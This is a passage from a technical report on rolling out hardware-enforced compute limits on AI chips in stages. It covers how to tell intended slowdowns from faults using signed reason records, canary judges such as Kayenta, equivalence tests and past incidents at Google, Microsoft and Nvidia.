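Stopping work from moving between clusters would be easier. Approvers could require operators to keep jobs in their assigned cluster during the test, or they could choose a comparison cluster that belongs to another company and doesn't share a job queue. But operators will be free to move work after the test, so a test run this way would measure the rule's effect on a cluster without showing how its users adapt.

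### From a limit that does nothing to the full limit

The rollout can begin with the non-binding stage, in which enforcement is on and the threshold in the example fleet is 100,000 chips. Any capacity lost to the update at this stage is a fault. For example, the guarantee processor might take too long to inspect data or mistake two separate jobs for one. Because this stage should not reduce operators' capacity, approvers could extend it to every cluster before tightening the limit anywhere. The clusters' rules would then differ only in the threshold, and approvers would not have to maintain two rulesets.

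Then the approvers lower the limit in steps. The table shows one possible sequence, starting in a cluster that runs one of the two 6,000-chip jobs. It assumes that the operators don't change their jobs.

| Step | Speed that jobs on more than 5,000 chips lose | Predicted loss in the first cluster | Predicted loss across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding stage | None | 0% | 0% |
| Light limit, first cluster only | 10% | 6% | 0.6% |
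| Medium limit, first cluster only | 25% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Full limit, first cluster only | 50% | 30% | 3% |
| Full limit in all clusters | 50% | 30% | 6% |

These steps change how much each job slows, and keep the job-size threshold at 5,000 chips after the non-binding stage. Lowering the threshold gradually would achieve little because there are so few large jobs. A threshold of 7,000 chips would restrict nothing, and one of 5,000 would restrict the whole 6,000-chip job at once. A cap that halts training can't slow a job partially, so the approvers can only lower the cap.

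Microsoft has lowered a limit in steps, though for a different purpose. According to *KEA*, Microsoft's engineers wanted to give each machine less power so that they could fit more machines into a data centre. They tested caps 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% below the original power limit. All the machines in a chassis had to share one cap, so the engineers assigned whole chassis to the test groups. Each test ran for more than 24 hours and used four groups of 120 machines, one for each combination of the cap being on or off and a processor feature that improved performance being on or off.

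At the 10% cap, machines without the feature processed about 1% less data per unit of processor time, and tighter caps had larger effects. Microsoft then adopted a fairly cautious cap. Its engineers wanted a limit that reduced performance only slightly, while approvers want a specific loss, but both can measure each cap's effect before trying the next.

The first binding step has to be large enough to measure. Liu and colleagues report that step times on Amazon's cluster varied by 20% from one run to the next before the company introduced Guard, and by 1% afterwards. The effect of a 10% limit could go unnoticed when step times vary by 20%, but would be obvious when they vary by 1%. Engineers should therefore find and repair slow machines before the rollout begins. The checks that Amazon runs on a suspect machine take one to two hours.

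A slowdown may show up quickly. In most of ByteDance's slow jobs, nearly every training step was slow by a similar amount, so a few were enough to measure the delay. But operators may take weeks to reorganise their work, so a rollout step that lasts only a day would be too short to show their response.

### What the non-binding stage cannot reveal

If no job reaches the limit, the most important code never runs. Google had this problem in 2025, according to an incident report that Willison (2025) quotes. On May 29, Google added new checks to the system that enforces customers' usage quotas and released them region by region. The release reached every region without exposing the fault, because the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change. Someone made such a change on June 12, and customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace began to receive errors.

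An earlier Google outage, in December 2020, began with a faulty measurement. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, the company said its engineers had moved a service for user identities to a new quota system that October but left parts of the old one in place. Those parts reported the service's usage as zero. The mistake went unnoticed until a grace period on enforcement ended and automated systems cut the service's quota. Google had safety checks for unintended quota changes, but none for a single service with zero reported load.

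A chip meter stuck at zero would pass the non-binding stage, because zero is below any limit. Engineers can catch this fault by comparing the meter's readings with job records during that stage, instead of checking only that nothing slowed down. To test the code that applies the limit, they can set aside a few machines, give them a very low threshold and run test jobs that exceed it. They should do this before the limit binds on real work.

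## Signals that tell an intended restriction from a fault

Once the limit starts to restrict real work, engineers need signals other than lost capacity to tell a working rule from a faulty one. No chip proposal lists these signals. The table below draws on reports that chips already produce, Google's release practice, and inference from the definition of a fault as any effect that the rule's text does not call for.

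| Signal | If the restriction is intended | If there is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reason records | Valid records cover the loss | Some loss has no record, or some records match no loss |
| Exempt jobs | They run as fast as in the comparison group | Some slow down or stop |
| Test jobs that the rule must limit | They slow by the stated amount | They run at full speed, or slow by the wrong amount |
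| Crashes, hangs and wrong results | No more than in the comparison group | More than in the comparison group |
| Silent chips | Any chip that stops leaves a record first | Chips stop responding and leave no record |
| Timing | The loss starts at the trigger and ends with the job | It starts early or late, or outlasts the job |
| Depth | The loss stops at the stated level | It goes deeper, or never gets there |
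| Appeals | Reviewers uphold few | Reviewers uphold many |

Approvers need to check several of these signals, because a fault can leave most of them unchanged. For example, a limit that never takes effect causes no crashes, slows no exempt jobs and gives nobody a reason to appeal.

### How chips already explain a slowdown

GPUs in data centres already report why they are running below full speed. Nvidia's *NvmlClocksEventReasons*, a page in the documentation for its monitoring software, lists what can limit a chip's clock speed, which sets how fast the chip works. The table gives the main reasons and, in its last column, ways engineers could use each one in a rollout.

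| Reported reason | Meaning | Use in a rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Nothing is running on the chip | Count these hours separately, because the operator may have moved the work |
| Application clock setting | Someone chose a lower speed | Ask the operator about it |
| Software power cap | The chip is staying within its power limit | Check whether the comparison group does the same |
| Software thermal slowdown | The chip or its memory would otherwise get too hot | Check whether the comparison group does the same |
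| Hardware slowdown | Heat, high power draw or a signal from the power supply has cut the clock by half or more | Inspect the machine |
| Sync boost | The chip is keeping pace with slower chips in its group | Look up the reasons on the other chips |

A hardware slowdown cuts a chip's clock by at least half, and the example rule also halves the speed of large training jobs. Engineers who look only at speed could easily confuse an overheated chip with a correctly limited one, so they also need to know the reason for the slowdown.

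A chip can report several reasons at once. In Nvidia's *NvmlClocksEventReasons* (2024), an older edition of the same page, each reason has its own number. The software power cap is 4 and the software thermal slowdown is 32, so a reading of 36 means both apply. Nvidia's software also records, in nanoseconds, how long a performance limit has held a chip back (*nvmlViolationTime_t Struct Reference*, 2024). AMD's *GPU violations* describes a similar tool for AMD chips, which takes a reading every 100 milliseconds.

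Sync boost is the most useful example to follow for training jobs, where one slow chip can delay thousands of others. When an operator puts several GPUs in a sync boost group, they all run at the highest clock speed the slowest one can reach. A GPU slowed this way reports "sync boost" as the reason, and Nvidia tells engineers to check the other GPUs in the group for the cause.

The existing reports would not be enough to identify a slowdown caused by a governance rule. Nvidia's list of reasons has no entry for such a rule, although the company notes that it may add reasons in future. The list also covers only clock speed. The memory controls described earlier slow a job without lowering the clock speed, so a chip under such a limit could correctly report that its clock was as high as possible. One of the existing codes is also ambiguous, because a chip may report a hardware slowdown during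 an ordinary change of clock speed.

### Reason records and unexplained loss

A reason record would extend the same idea to governance rules. It is a signed log entry from the chip that shows which rule limited which job, and by how much. No published design includes one, but a guarantee processor could produce it, because it applies the limit and can already sign statements about past work.

To be useful in a test, a record needs the version of the rule, an identifier for the job, the reading that set off the limit, the depth of the cut, and the times when the limit began and ended. Engineers can then check each record before they accept it. They should reject one that cites an expired version of the rule, one for a job on 4,800 chips when the rule starts above 5,000, and one that shows a deeper cut than the rule allows. The rest are valid, and they give the key measure:

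**Unexplained loss = measured loss − loss covered by valid reason records**

The first cluster in the example fleet has 10,000 chips. At the full limit it should lose 30% of its capacity, or 504,000 of its 1.68 million chip-hours a week. If engineers measure a loss of 588,000 chip-hours and find valid records for only 504,000, the other 84,000 are unexplained. That is 5% of the cluster's capacity, equivalent to 500 chips sitting idle all week. Engineers would then look for machines that had stopped reporting and chips that had slowed because of heat or power. Approvers have to decide beforehand how much unexplained loss they will tolerate, since no measurement of a cluster is exact.

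The figure can also be negative. If the records cover 504,000 chip-hours but the cluster lost only 100,000, the chips may have logged a limit that they never applied, or the operator may have given work to chips that used to be idle. Engineers can tell the two apart by timing the large job, which should run at half speed if the limit is being applied.

Chips that wait for limited chips need records too. In the earlier example of a 5,000-chip job with five limited chips, the records of those five would account for the lost work of only 2.5 chips, but the job would lose the work of 2,500, so almost the whole loss would look like a fault. A record modelled on sync boost could show that a chip was waiting and which chip held it up. Engineers could then trace the delay to the rule or to an unrelated broken machine. Applying the rule to whole clusters avoids most of this problem, because every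 chip in a job then has its own record.

Reason records would take little space. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full log of every operation would grow by about 10 kilobytes per second for each chip. For the 6,000-chip job, that is about 36 terabytes a week. If each chip instead wrote a one-kilobyte reason record every hour, the job would produce about one gigabyte a week. Petrie and Aarne also want the guarantee processor to have enough permanent memory for months of logs, so a chip could keep its records through a long test.

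Protecting privacy is harder, because the records would reveal the size and timing of a developer's largest training runs. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping logs on site and opening them only after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or releasing them after a delay. Neither option suits a staged rollout, in which approvers must judge one step before they start the next. A compromise would be to release totals immediately and keep the details sealed. Petrie and colleagues describe how guarantee processors could combine detailed claims from many chips into a general one. The processors could similarly combine reason records into one weekly figure for each cluster.

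### Valid records for the wrong jobs

Reason records have a serious weakness because they do not reveal when a rule has been applied to the wrong job. For example, a climate research group might run a simulation on 6,000 chips that the guarantee processors mistake for training. The processors would halve its speed and sign records that correctly give the rule, the job and the depth of the cut. Every lost chip-hour would have a valid record, so the unexplained loss would be zero, even though the rule should never have touched the simulation. Checking the records more carefully would not help, because the same processor makes the mistaken judgement and records it.

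The mistake could also be in the rule itself. If approvers wanted to restrict training but wrote "any job on more than 5,000 chips", the guarantee processors would be applying the rule correctly when they slowed the simulation. The loss would then count as an intended restriction, even if unwelcome, and approvers would have to amend the text, because repairing the update would not help. They can catch this error by comparing the jobs that the chips limited with the list of jobs behind the predicted loss.

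To catch the first kind of error, engineers need jobs whose correct treatment they know without relying on the chip. Google's engineers solved a similar problem for web services. A server returns the error code 404 when it can't find a page, either because the user typed or followed a wrong address or because the server has wrongly stopped supplying a page that exists. If someone posts a broken link on a popular forum, 404 errors multiply even though the new version of the service is fine. Google therefore suggests leaving this family of error codes out of the canary evaluation. Instead, engineers regularly request a page that they know exists and include the result.

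A slow training job on a governed chip could likewise be caused by the rule or by a fault. Engineers could exclude slowdowns in jobs the rule covers from their health checks and instead run two test jobs: an exempt job that should run at full speed and a job that the rule must limit.

### Jobs that the rule should leave alone

An exempt job should run at the same speed on both sides of the test. Engineers can check this on real exempt jobs as well as test jobs, provided they choose the right measure. Google warns against judging a release by a machine's total load, because other programs contribute to it, and prefers the processor time that a request used while it was running. For AI jobs, the equivalent is the number of training steps or answers per second while the job has its chips.

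Queue time needs to be measured separately from run time. A large job at half speed occupies its chips for twice as long, so exempt jobs may wait longer to start even if the rule works perfectly. Approvers can predict this delay along with the capacity loss. If they compared only the total time from submission to completion for exempt jobs, they might mistake the delay for a fault in the update.

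The most informative exempt jobs are those that closely resemble restricted ones. For the 5,000-chip rule, engineers could run two separate 3,000-chip training jobs side by side, which a faulty meter might count as one. They could also run a 6,000-chip simulation, or a 6,000-chip service that only answers users' requests. Petrie and Aarne point out that researchers still need to assemble a collection of permitted and forbidden workloads for developing and testing such checks. Until then, each group of approvers would have to assemble its own.

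Microsoft had no such probe in August 2007, when its Windows Genuine Advantage servers began to reject genuine copies of Windows. The system checked whether a copy was legitimate and switched off some features if it was not. According to Microsoft's *So what happened?*, someone accidentally sent unfinished code to the live servers before they had received a related change to their encryption. Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007) reports that the failure began at about 3:30 on a Friday afternoon and that staff discovered it that evening through forum posts and customer support. They fixed it at about 11:15 the next morning, almost 20 hours after it began. The failure affected fewer than 12,000 computers.

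Microsoft had designed the check so that every copy of Windows would pass if its servers were unavailable. That protection did not help here because the servers were running but returning wrong results. Similarly, a fallback for chips that lose contact with the approvers would not help an operator whose chip had received a valid update but was misapplying it.

Microsoft reversed the change within 30 minutes, but this fixed only activation, the separate step that registers a new copy. The validation check kept rejecting genuine copies. Staff had expected it to recover too, and they had no monitoring to show that it hadn't. A test computer running the validation check on a genuine copy every few minutes would have revealed both the original failure and the incomplete repair.

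### Jobs that the rule must limit

Operators complain when a rule slows the wrong job but have no reason to report a job that it should have slowed, so engineers have to look for those jobs themselves. In 2021, for example, Nvidia tried to make a graphics card less attractive to people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that software for the new RTX 3060 card would detect features of the mining algorithm and cut the card's mining speed by around 50%. In this report's terms, mining was in scope and everything else, including games, was exempt.

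Nvidia's mining limit on the GeForce RTX 3060 lasted less than a month. Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the company sent a new driver to software developers and members of Microsoft's early testing programme. The driver mistakenly included internal code that removed the limit in some configurations. Notebookcheck reported mining speeds of 25 million calculations per second with the limit and 45 to 50 million with the new driver.

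The cards accepted only drivers signed by Nvidia, as designed, but Nvidia had signed the faulty one. That driver had no expiry date, so owners could keep using it after Nvidia withdrew it. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* reports that the company later released a driver with an updated limit and required it for cards shipped from mid-May. This didn't affect cards already sold. The update lifetime in the flexHEG design would at least have forced owners to replace the faulty driver within months.

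Two technology websites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, discovered the mistake when they mined on the card and it no longer slowed down. In effect, they had run a job that the rule was supposed to limit. The driver went first to a limited group of users, much as in a staged release. Most of the signals in the table would still not have revealed the mistake, because the driver reduced nobody's capacity and the people it affected were glad to have it.

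Engineers testing a chip rule should therefore run such jobs at every stage and after every update, including updates meant to change something else. They should time each job with an independent clock instead of relying on the speed reported by the chip. Since Nvidia's mistake affected only some configurations, they should also vary the training software, the type of model and the way the work is divided between chips. A successful test shows only that the limit works in the configuration tested.

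### Counting false and missed restrictions

With enough jobs, engineers can measure the rates of false restrictions (exempt jobs that the chips limited) and missed restrictions (jobs that the chips should have limited but didn't). At the real threshold of 5,000 chips, a cluster runs too few large jobs for these rates to be reliable, so the stage with a lowered threshold is more useful for measuring them.

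Suppose the lowered rule halves the speed of every training job on more than 100 chips. In one week the canary cluster runs 1,000 jobs, and the rule applies to 50 of them.

| | Chips limited the job | Chips did not limit it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule covers the job | 45 | 5 missed restrictions | 50 |
| Job is exempt | 19 false restrictions | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The chips failed to limit 5 of the 50 jobs in scope, or 10%, and wrongly limited 19 of the 950 exempt jobs, or 2%. Because exempt jobs were so numerous, those 19 made up 30% of the 64 jobs the chips limited. Overall accuracy would hide both problems, since the chips treated 97.6% of the jobs correctly but a rule that never limited anything would have scored 95%.

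The two errors can also cancel out in the capacity figures. Suppose each of the 50 jobs in scope uses 3,800 chip-hours that week and should lose half of them. The predicted loss is then 50 × 1,900 = 95,000 chip-hours. The 45 jobs that the chips correctly limited lose 85,500. If each of the 19 wrongly limited jobs uses 1,000 chip-hours and loses 500, they lose another 9,500, which brings the total to 95,000. The measured loss then matches the prediction and every lost chip-hour has a valid reason record, even though the chips missed 5 jobs and wrongly limited 19.

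To fill in such a table, engineers need to find out what each job really was. They can ask the owners of all 64 limited jobs. The five missed restrictions are harder to find among the 936 other jobs, and a random check of 100 would have a 57% chance of missing all five. It makes more sense to start with the jobs on more than 100 chips that the guarantee processors classified as something other than training.

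Governments face the same pair of errors when they tighten checks on who may receive a benefit. The Indian state of Jharkhand introduced biometric identity checks for subsidised food rations, partly to reduce the amount of benefits that never reached the people entitled to them. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports, from large randomised experiments and natural experiments, that corruption fell but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

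Stopping a corrupt claim and turning away an entitled family both reduce how much food a programme hands out. An official who looked only at that total would have counted both as savings. Muralidharan and colleagues could tell them apart because they measured corruption and the losses of legitimate beneficiaries separately. Likewise, a report that a chip rule removed 6% of the fleet's capacity does not show whose capacity it removed.

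### Crashes, hangs, wrong results and silent chips

A rule that slows a job should not make a chip crash, freeze or produce a wrong answer. Crashes are therefore as useful a signal here as in the first ring of an ordinary release, and engineers can interpret them without knowing the predicted loss of capacity.

Telling a restriction from a fault requires knowing how often chips fail without the rule. In a cluster that Lablup describes, 504 GPUs had 17 failures in 55 days. Lablup also cites Meta, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on up to 16,384 GPUs. A 10,000-chip cluster would have about six failures a day at the first rate and about five interruptions a day at the second. Five failures in a canary cluster on its first day under a new rule would therefore be normal, and only a higher rate than in the comparison cluster would suggest a fault.

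Nvidia's driver records many hardware and software failures as numbered XID codes, which help engineers find the cause. Code 79 means a GPU has lost its connection to the server and someone must restart the machine, while code 94 means a contained memory error that requires restarting only the program. If one code became much more common in the canary group, engineers would know which kind of failure to investigate.

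Only 10 of Lablup's 17 failures had such a code. In two others, operators could no longer reach the machine, and the remaining five included problems such as lost performance. When Lablup compared 751 measurements taken around the 10 coded failures, none stood out in every type of failure. Its operators noticed slow machines only by comparing one training session with another, because they didn't record the speed of each training step. Without that record, engineers in a rollout could mistake a failing machine for one that the rule had slowed.

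A correctly applied limit can still crash a training job. Programs that coordinate training across many chips may abandon a job if a message takes too long to arrive, and a bandwidth limit could delay messages past that timeout. The crash would count as a fault even though the chips held traffic at the stated level, because the rule is meant only to slow communication. To fix it, approvers could have operators lengthen the timeout before the next stage.

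Wrong results are easier to interpret because a limit on speed should not change what a program calculates. Engineers can run a job that always gives the same output, with and without the limit, and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne propose that guarantee processors recalculate randomly chosen parts of a chip's work to check that the chip did what the developer declared. These checks could also reveal a limit that corrupts data.

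Some rules require a chip to stop, for instance because a training run has reached its cap or the chip has missed a required update. To ordinary monitoring software, such a chip could look much like a broken one. But when the stop is intended, a guarantee processor can sign a record of the reason before it stops the work, and can keep answering status requests afterwards. Engineers should treat a chip that stops responding without leaving a record as faulty until they find the cause. The cause might be tampering, since a chip whose enclosure has wiped its secret keys can no longer sign anything.

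### When the loss begins and ends

The timing of a slowdown helps distinguish a triggered limit from a fault. Under the 5,000-chip rule, nothing should change when operators install the update. A large training job should run at a steady half speed from start to finish, and the chips should return to full speed when it ends. If the whole cluster slows on the day of installation, the update itself is taking up capacity. If the chips are still slow when they begin their next job, the guarantee processors have failed to lift the limit.

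Weekly or monthly totals can hide these differences. If an intended restriction slows a 6,000-chip job to half speed for five days, starting two days after installation, the job loses the work of 3,000 chips for 120 hours, or 360,000 chip-hours. A faulty limit might slow the same chips by a quarter but last ten days, continuing into later jobs. It would remove the work of 1,500 chips for 240 hours, which is also 360,000 chip-hours. The two-week totals would be identical, but a daily chart would show that the faulty limit slows the chips half as much and lasts twice as long.

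Google's engineers warn of a similar problem with measurements that cover too long a period. In their example, a canary test lasts 30 minutes but the monitoring system counts errors per hour. The count therefore includes errors from an unrelated event just before the test, and the system rejects a good release. Engineers should use measuring periods no longer than the test. For chips, a step that lasts a day needs readings at least every hour, and existing Nvidia and AMD tools work on far shorter timescales.

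Timing also reveals the double-counting bug described earlier, because the bug halts a run before it reaches its cap. When a run halts, engineers can make their own rough estimate of the operations used from the number of chips, the hours worked and the usual speed, and compare that estimate with the cap.

The depth of a slowdown is harder to interpret when it has more than one cause. A chip in a limited job may also overheat, and a hardware slowdown could then push the job well below half speed. Nvidia's existing system can report several reasons together. Engineers would need reason records alongside those reports to attribute only the drop to half speed to the rule.

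A restriction can continue after the fault that caused it has been fixed. After Microsoft repaired its validation servers in 2007, each affected computer kept its features switched off and displayed a warning until its owner validated it again. A chip could similarly stay limited after approvers had replaced a faulty rule, so engineers should time exempt jobs again after every correction to check that the chips have returned to normal.

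### Appeals that reviewers uphold

Operators know what their jobs are for, so they may notice a mistaken restriction before engineers do. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of faults, because operators whose jobs the rule correctly slowed may complain just as often. Approvers should instead count the appeals that reviewers uphold after examining the job.

In the example with 64 limited jobs, 30 owners might appeal and reviewers might uphold 12 of the appeals, which would show that at least 12 restrictions were false. Another seven owners of exempt jobs never appealed, perhaps because the paperwork would have been more trouble than the delay, so the true number is 19. The number of upheld appeals is therefore a minimum, and pending appeals could raise it.

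Some developers will stay silent to protect their secrets, because proving that a job was allowed could mean revealing it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that such a developer could instead build a small, harmless job that triggers the same mistake. A reviewer could run it on a test chip and see whether the chip limits it. If it does, the test would prove that the rule can misfire in that way, which is enough to justify a repair, but it would not prove that the original job was exempt.

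A review on the developer's own premises might work for the original job. Petrie and Aarne propose that a language model running locally could examine records of what the chip did, so the developer could be confident that nothing beyond the model's findings was leaving the site. Their proposal is meant for routine checks of jobs, but approvers could adapt it to appeals by letting the model release only a verdict. Someone would first have to test how often its verdicts were wrong.

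Operators will not appeal when a job that should have been restricted is not. To catch these missed violations, Petrie and Aarne suggest improving the software that classifies jobs from time to time and running each new version on past records. This could also reveal exempt jobs that the old version wrongly limited, including those whose owners never complained.

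## Deciding whether to continue, pause or withdraw

At every step of the rollout, approvers must use these signals to decide whether to continue, pause or withdraw the rule. Software companies often automate this kind of decision with a program called a judge. An ordinary judge would fail a rule that reduces computing capacity as intended and pass one that has no effect. Tests from drug regulation, psychology and software engineering could replace it, although no published proposal applies them to chip rules.

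### How a standard judge treats a restriction

Kayenta is a judge that Netflix has used extensively and that comes with Spinnaker, an open-source tool for releasing software. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, it collects readings of each measurement, such as throughput or errors, from the canary group and from a baseline, its name for the comparison group. It then applies a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the readings together and checks whether the canary group's readings tend to fall at one end. The test also gives an estimate of the difference between the groups and a 98% confidence interval. Kayenta marks a measurement as too high or too low only if three conditions hold:

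- The whole interval lies outside a tolerance band around zero, which extends a quarter of the estimated difference in each direction.
- The ratio of the canary group's average to the baseline's is beyond a set limit. Spinnaker's *Configure a canary* gives the default as 1.0, so any difference is enough.
- Engineers have told Kayenta that a change in this direction is bad.

The light limit in the earlier sequence slows the one large job in a 10,000-chip cluster by 10%, which should cut the cluster's capacity by 6%. Suppose engineers configure Kayenta to fail the release if throughput drops. If the rule works, Kayenta might estimate a 6% loss with an interval of 5–7%. The tolerance band extends only 1.5 points on either side of zero and the ratio is 0.94, so Kayenta marks throughput as too low. If a bug keeps the limit from taking effect, the estimated loss is close to zero and throughput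 passes.

Kayenta then scores the release by the percentage of measurements that passed. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests stopping at once if a run scores below 75 and requiring at least 95 on the last run. If throughput is one of four measurements and the other three pass, the working rule fails on throughput and scores 75, which is too low for the last run, while the broken rule scores 100 and passes.

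Engineers could loosen the limit on the ratio to 0.9, but Kayenta would then pass the result whether the loss was 9%, 6% or zero. None of its standard settings requires a drop.

Google's judge has a similar bias. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a system that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day by testing whether the canary is "meaningfully worse". The system also learns from past releases and starts to ignore a check that often fails, so an unusual but desirable change can fail at first and pass on a later attempt. Davidovič and Beyer warn that users who keep retrying a dangerous change can get it accepted in the same way. If approvers retried a restrictive rule until it passed, the judge could end up ignoring lost throughput, including losses caused by a fault.

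Google's system lets engineers define a measurement differently for the two groups, so they could compare the canary cluster's throughput with 94% of the comparison cluster's. The two figures would match if the rule cut throughput by the intended 6%, and the canary cluster's would be higher if the rule had no effect.

That corrects the direction of the test, but a judge that passes a release whenever it finds no difference will also pass releases with very noisy data. In one of Spinnaker's examples, a delay grows by 23% although engineers allow only 20%, and the release passes because the readings vary too much for the judge to find a difference.

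### Silent chips can drop out of the score

By default, Kayenta removes missing readings before it compares the groups, which could hide chips that have stopped responding. Suppose engineers are comparing average speed per chip, and 500 of the 10,000 chips in the canary cluster stop responding. The average now covers only the 9,500 chips that still report, so it may not change.

A whole measurement can be missing too, for instance if a faulty update stops chips from sending reason records. Kayenta leaves a missing measurement out of the score unless engineers have marked it as required. The release fails automatically only if at least half the measurements are missing, so a release missing four of its ten measurements could still score 100.

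Engineers can instead have Kayenta replace missing readings with zeros. This works for throughput, because it is safest to assume that a chip with no readings is doing no work. It would be misleading for error counts, because a dead chip would appear to have no errors.

For a chip rule, engineers should measure the cluster's total output, mark every measurement as mandatory and check the reporting chips against a full list. They can check job records in a similar way. If a scheduler assigns exempt jobs at random to two equal clusters, each cluster should supply about half of the records. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) provides a test that warns, while data are still arriving, if the split is too uneven to be chance. Lindon and Malek cite an experiment that accidentally lost members of one group, where each member's chance of being lost depended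 on their result. Comparing only the remaining members in such a case gives a biased answer.

### Testing whether the loss matches the prediction

A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that two things match, because there may be too few measurements to detect a meaningful difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) make this point in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* and recommend equivalence testing, which assumes that a large difference exists until the data rule it out.

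For a chip rule, the difference that matters is the gap between the measured loss and the predicted loss. Approvers choose a margin in advance, and engineers then run two one-sided tests, a method that Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains in detail. One test has to rule out a loss below the margin, and the other a loss above it. With a large number of measurements, the rule passes at the 5% level if both of these hold:

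**(measured loss − lowest acceptable loss) ÷ standard error ≥ 1.645**

**(highest acceptable loss − measured loss) ÷ standard error ≥ 1.645**

The standard error indicates how far the measured loss is likely to be from the true loss. Suppose the predicted loss is 6% and the margin is 1.5 points, so the acceptable range is 4.5–7.5%. Engineers measure a loss of 6.8% with a standard error of 0.4 points. The measured loss is 2.3 points above the lower limit, or 2.3 ÷ 0.4 = 5.75 standard errors, and 0.7 points below the upper limit, or 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75 standard errors. The rule therefore passes, but only narrowly.

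Engineers can reach the same decision with a 90% confidence interval, which is the measured loss plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. Here it runs from 6.1% to just under 7.5%, barely inside the acceptable range. A measured loss of 6.9% with the same standard error would have failed.

Under the equivalence test, a noisier measurement makes a release less likely to pass. If the standard error were 1 point, the interval would run from 5.2% to 8.4% and the rule would not pass. An ordinary test would show no significant difference between 6.8% and 6%, and a judge that relied on it would approve the release. A rule that does nothing would also fail the equivalence test, because its measured loss would be near zero, far below 4.5%.

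The narrow pass depends on having enough independent measurements. With fewer, the standard error is itself uncertain, so engineers have to replace 1.645 with a larger number. For eight comparisons between the clusters, that number is 1.895, and the example would fail. A result of 1.75 would need at least 17 comparisons to pass.

### Choosing the margin and the number of measurements

The margin has to be smaller than the predicted loss, or a rule that removes nothing could pass. Beyond that, the margin depends on how large an error the approvers can accept. In a 10,000-chip cluster, 1.5 percentage points is the work of 150 chips. Drug regulators make a similar choice when comparing a generic drug with the original. Tomek and colleagues describe the regulators' standard, which requires the 90% interval for the ratio between the two drugs to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. The same ratios would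 allow losses of 4.8–7.5% for a predicted loss of 6%.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that margins set in advance are rarely easy to defend. They would rather analysts report the smallest margin that the data support. In the example, engineers would report with 95% confidence that the loss was within about 1.46 points of the prediction. Critics they cite object that any result passes a test whose margin comes from that result. Koobs and Koning reply that the figure is still a valid limit on the error and is more useful to decision-makers.

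Approvers have reason to use both a margin fixed in advance and the smallest margin the evidence supports. Fixing a margin in advance prevents anyone from changing it later to keep or reject a rule. The smallest supported margin would help when several states hold a veto and disagree about how much error is acceptable, because each could compare the figure with its own limit.

A tight margin takes many measurements. Lakens gives an approximate formula for the number needed in each group. For an 80% chance of passing a rule whose true loss equals the prediction, it comes to:

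**Measurements per group ≈ 17.1 × (standard deviation ÷ margin)²**

The standard deviation is how much the measurements typically vary. If it is 3 points and the margin is 1.5, engineers need about 70 measurements in each group. At one a day per group, that would take ten weeks, and probably longer because the same training job affects many days in a row. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points, about 18 per group would be enough. Halving the margin would quadruple either number. Engineers can often save time by reducing the variation, for example by timing the large job directly.

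### How many wrong restrictions could remain

Missed and false restrictions can cancel out, so the total loss can match closely even when there are mistakes. Approvers therefore need a separate limit on each. When engineers find no errors, they can use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the error rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, explains the rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the side effect's rate is 3 divided by the number of patients.

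If engineers check 3,000 exempt jobs and find that the chips limited none of them, the true rate of false restrictions could still be as high as 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. In a fleet that runs 5,000 jobs a week, the chips could then wrongly limit up to five jobs a week. The canary cluster in the earlier example ran 950 exempt jobs a week, so it would need a little over three weeks to run 3,000.

The limit holds only for jobs like those in the sample. If only 30 of the 3,000 were large simulations, which a chip is most likely to misclassify as training, the rate for simulations could be as high as 10%. Repeated runs of one program also provide less evidence than the same number of different jobs. Approvers should therefore set a limit for each important type of exempt job and run test jobs for any type with too few in the sample.

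The same arithmetic applies to jobs the chips should limit but don't. If the chips limit all 50 covered jobs in a week, they could still be missing up to 6% of such jobs. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take 300 covered jobs without a miss.

### Why repeated looks need different tests

Engineers will want to check the results of a rollout every day, but an ordinary statistical test keeps its stated false-alarm rate only if they run it once, at a time chosen in advance. If nothing has changed and they run a test at the 5% level each day for ten days on all the data so far, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

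*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that Netflix developers using Kayenta repeatedly ran tests designed to be used only once, in order to find faults sooner. To measure the effect, the researchers simulated 100 releases in which the two software versions were identical. They tested at the 5% level after every new pair of readings, up to 5,000 pairs. The Mann-Whitney test raised a false alarm in 57 of the 100 releases. The researchers' own sequential test, which stays valid however often engineers check the results, raised none.

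The sequential test also took only about 11 seconds to detect a real bug that stopped videos from playing, whereas Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

Lindon and colleagues compare the full distribution of readings instead of only the averages, which would be useful for chips. A cluster loses 6% of its capacity whether 6,000 chips slow by 10%, as the light limit requires, or 600 chips stop completely. The average speed is the same in both cases, but the distribution of speeds is very different.

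Equivalence tests are also more likely to pass a faulty rule by chance if engineers check every day and stop at the first pass. Koobs and Koning offer a sequential version of the test that works like a pair of bets, each starting with one unit of money. In the example, one bet is against the claim that the true loss is 7.5% or more, and the other is against the claim that it is 4.5% or less. If a claim is true, the bet against it makes no profit on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The rule passes when both bets are worth at least 20 units.

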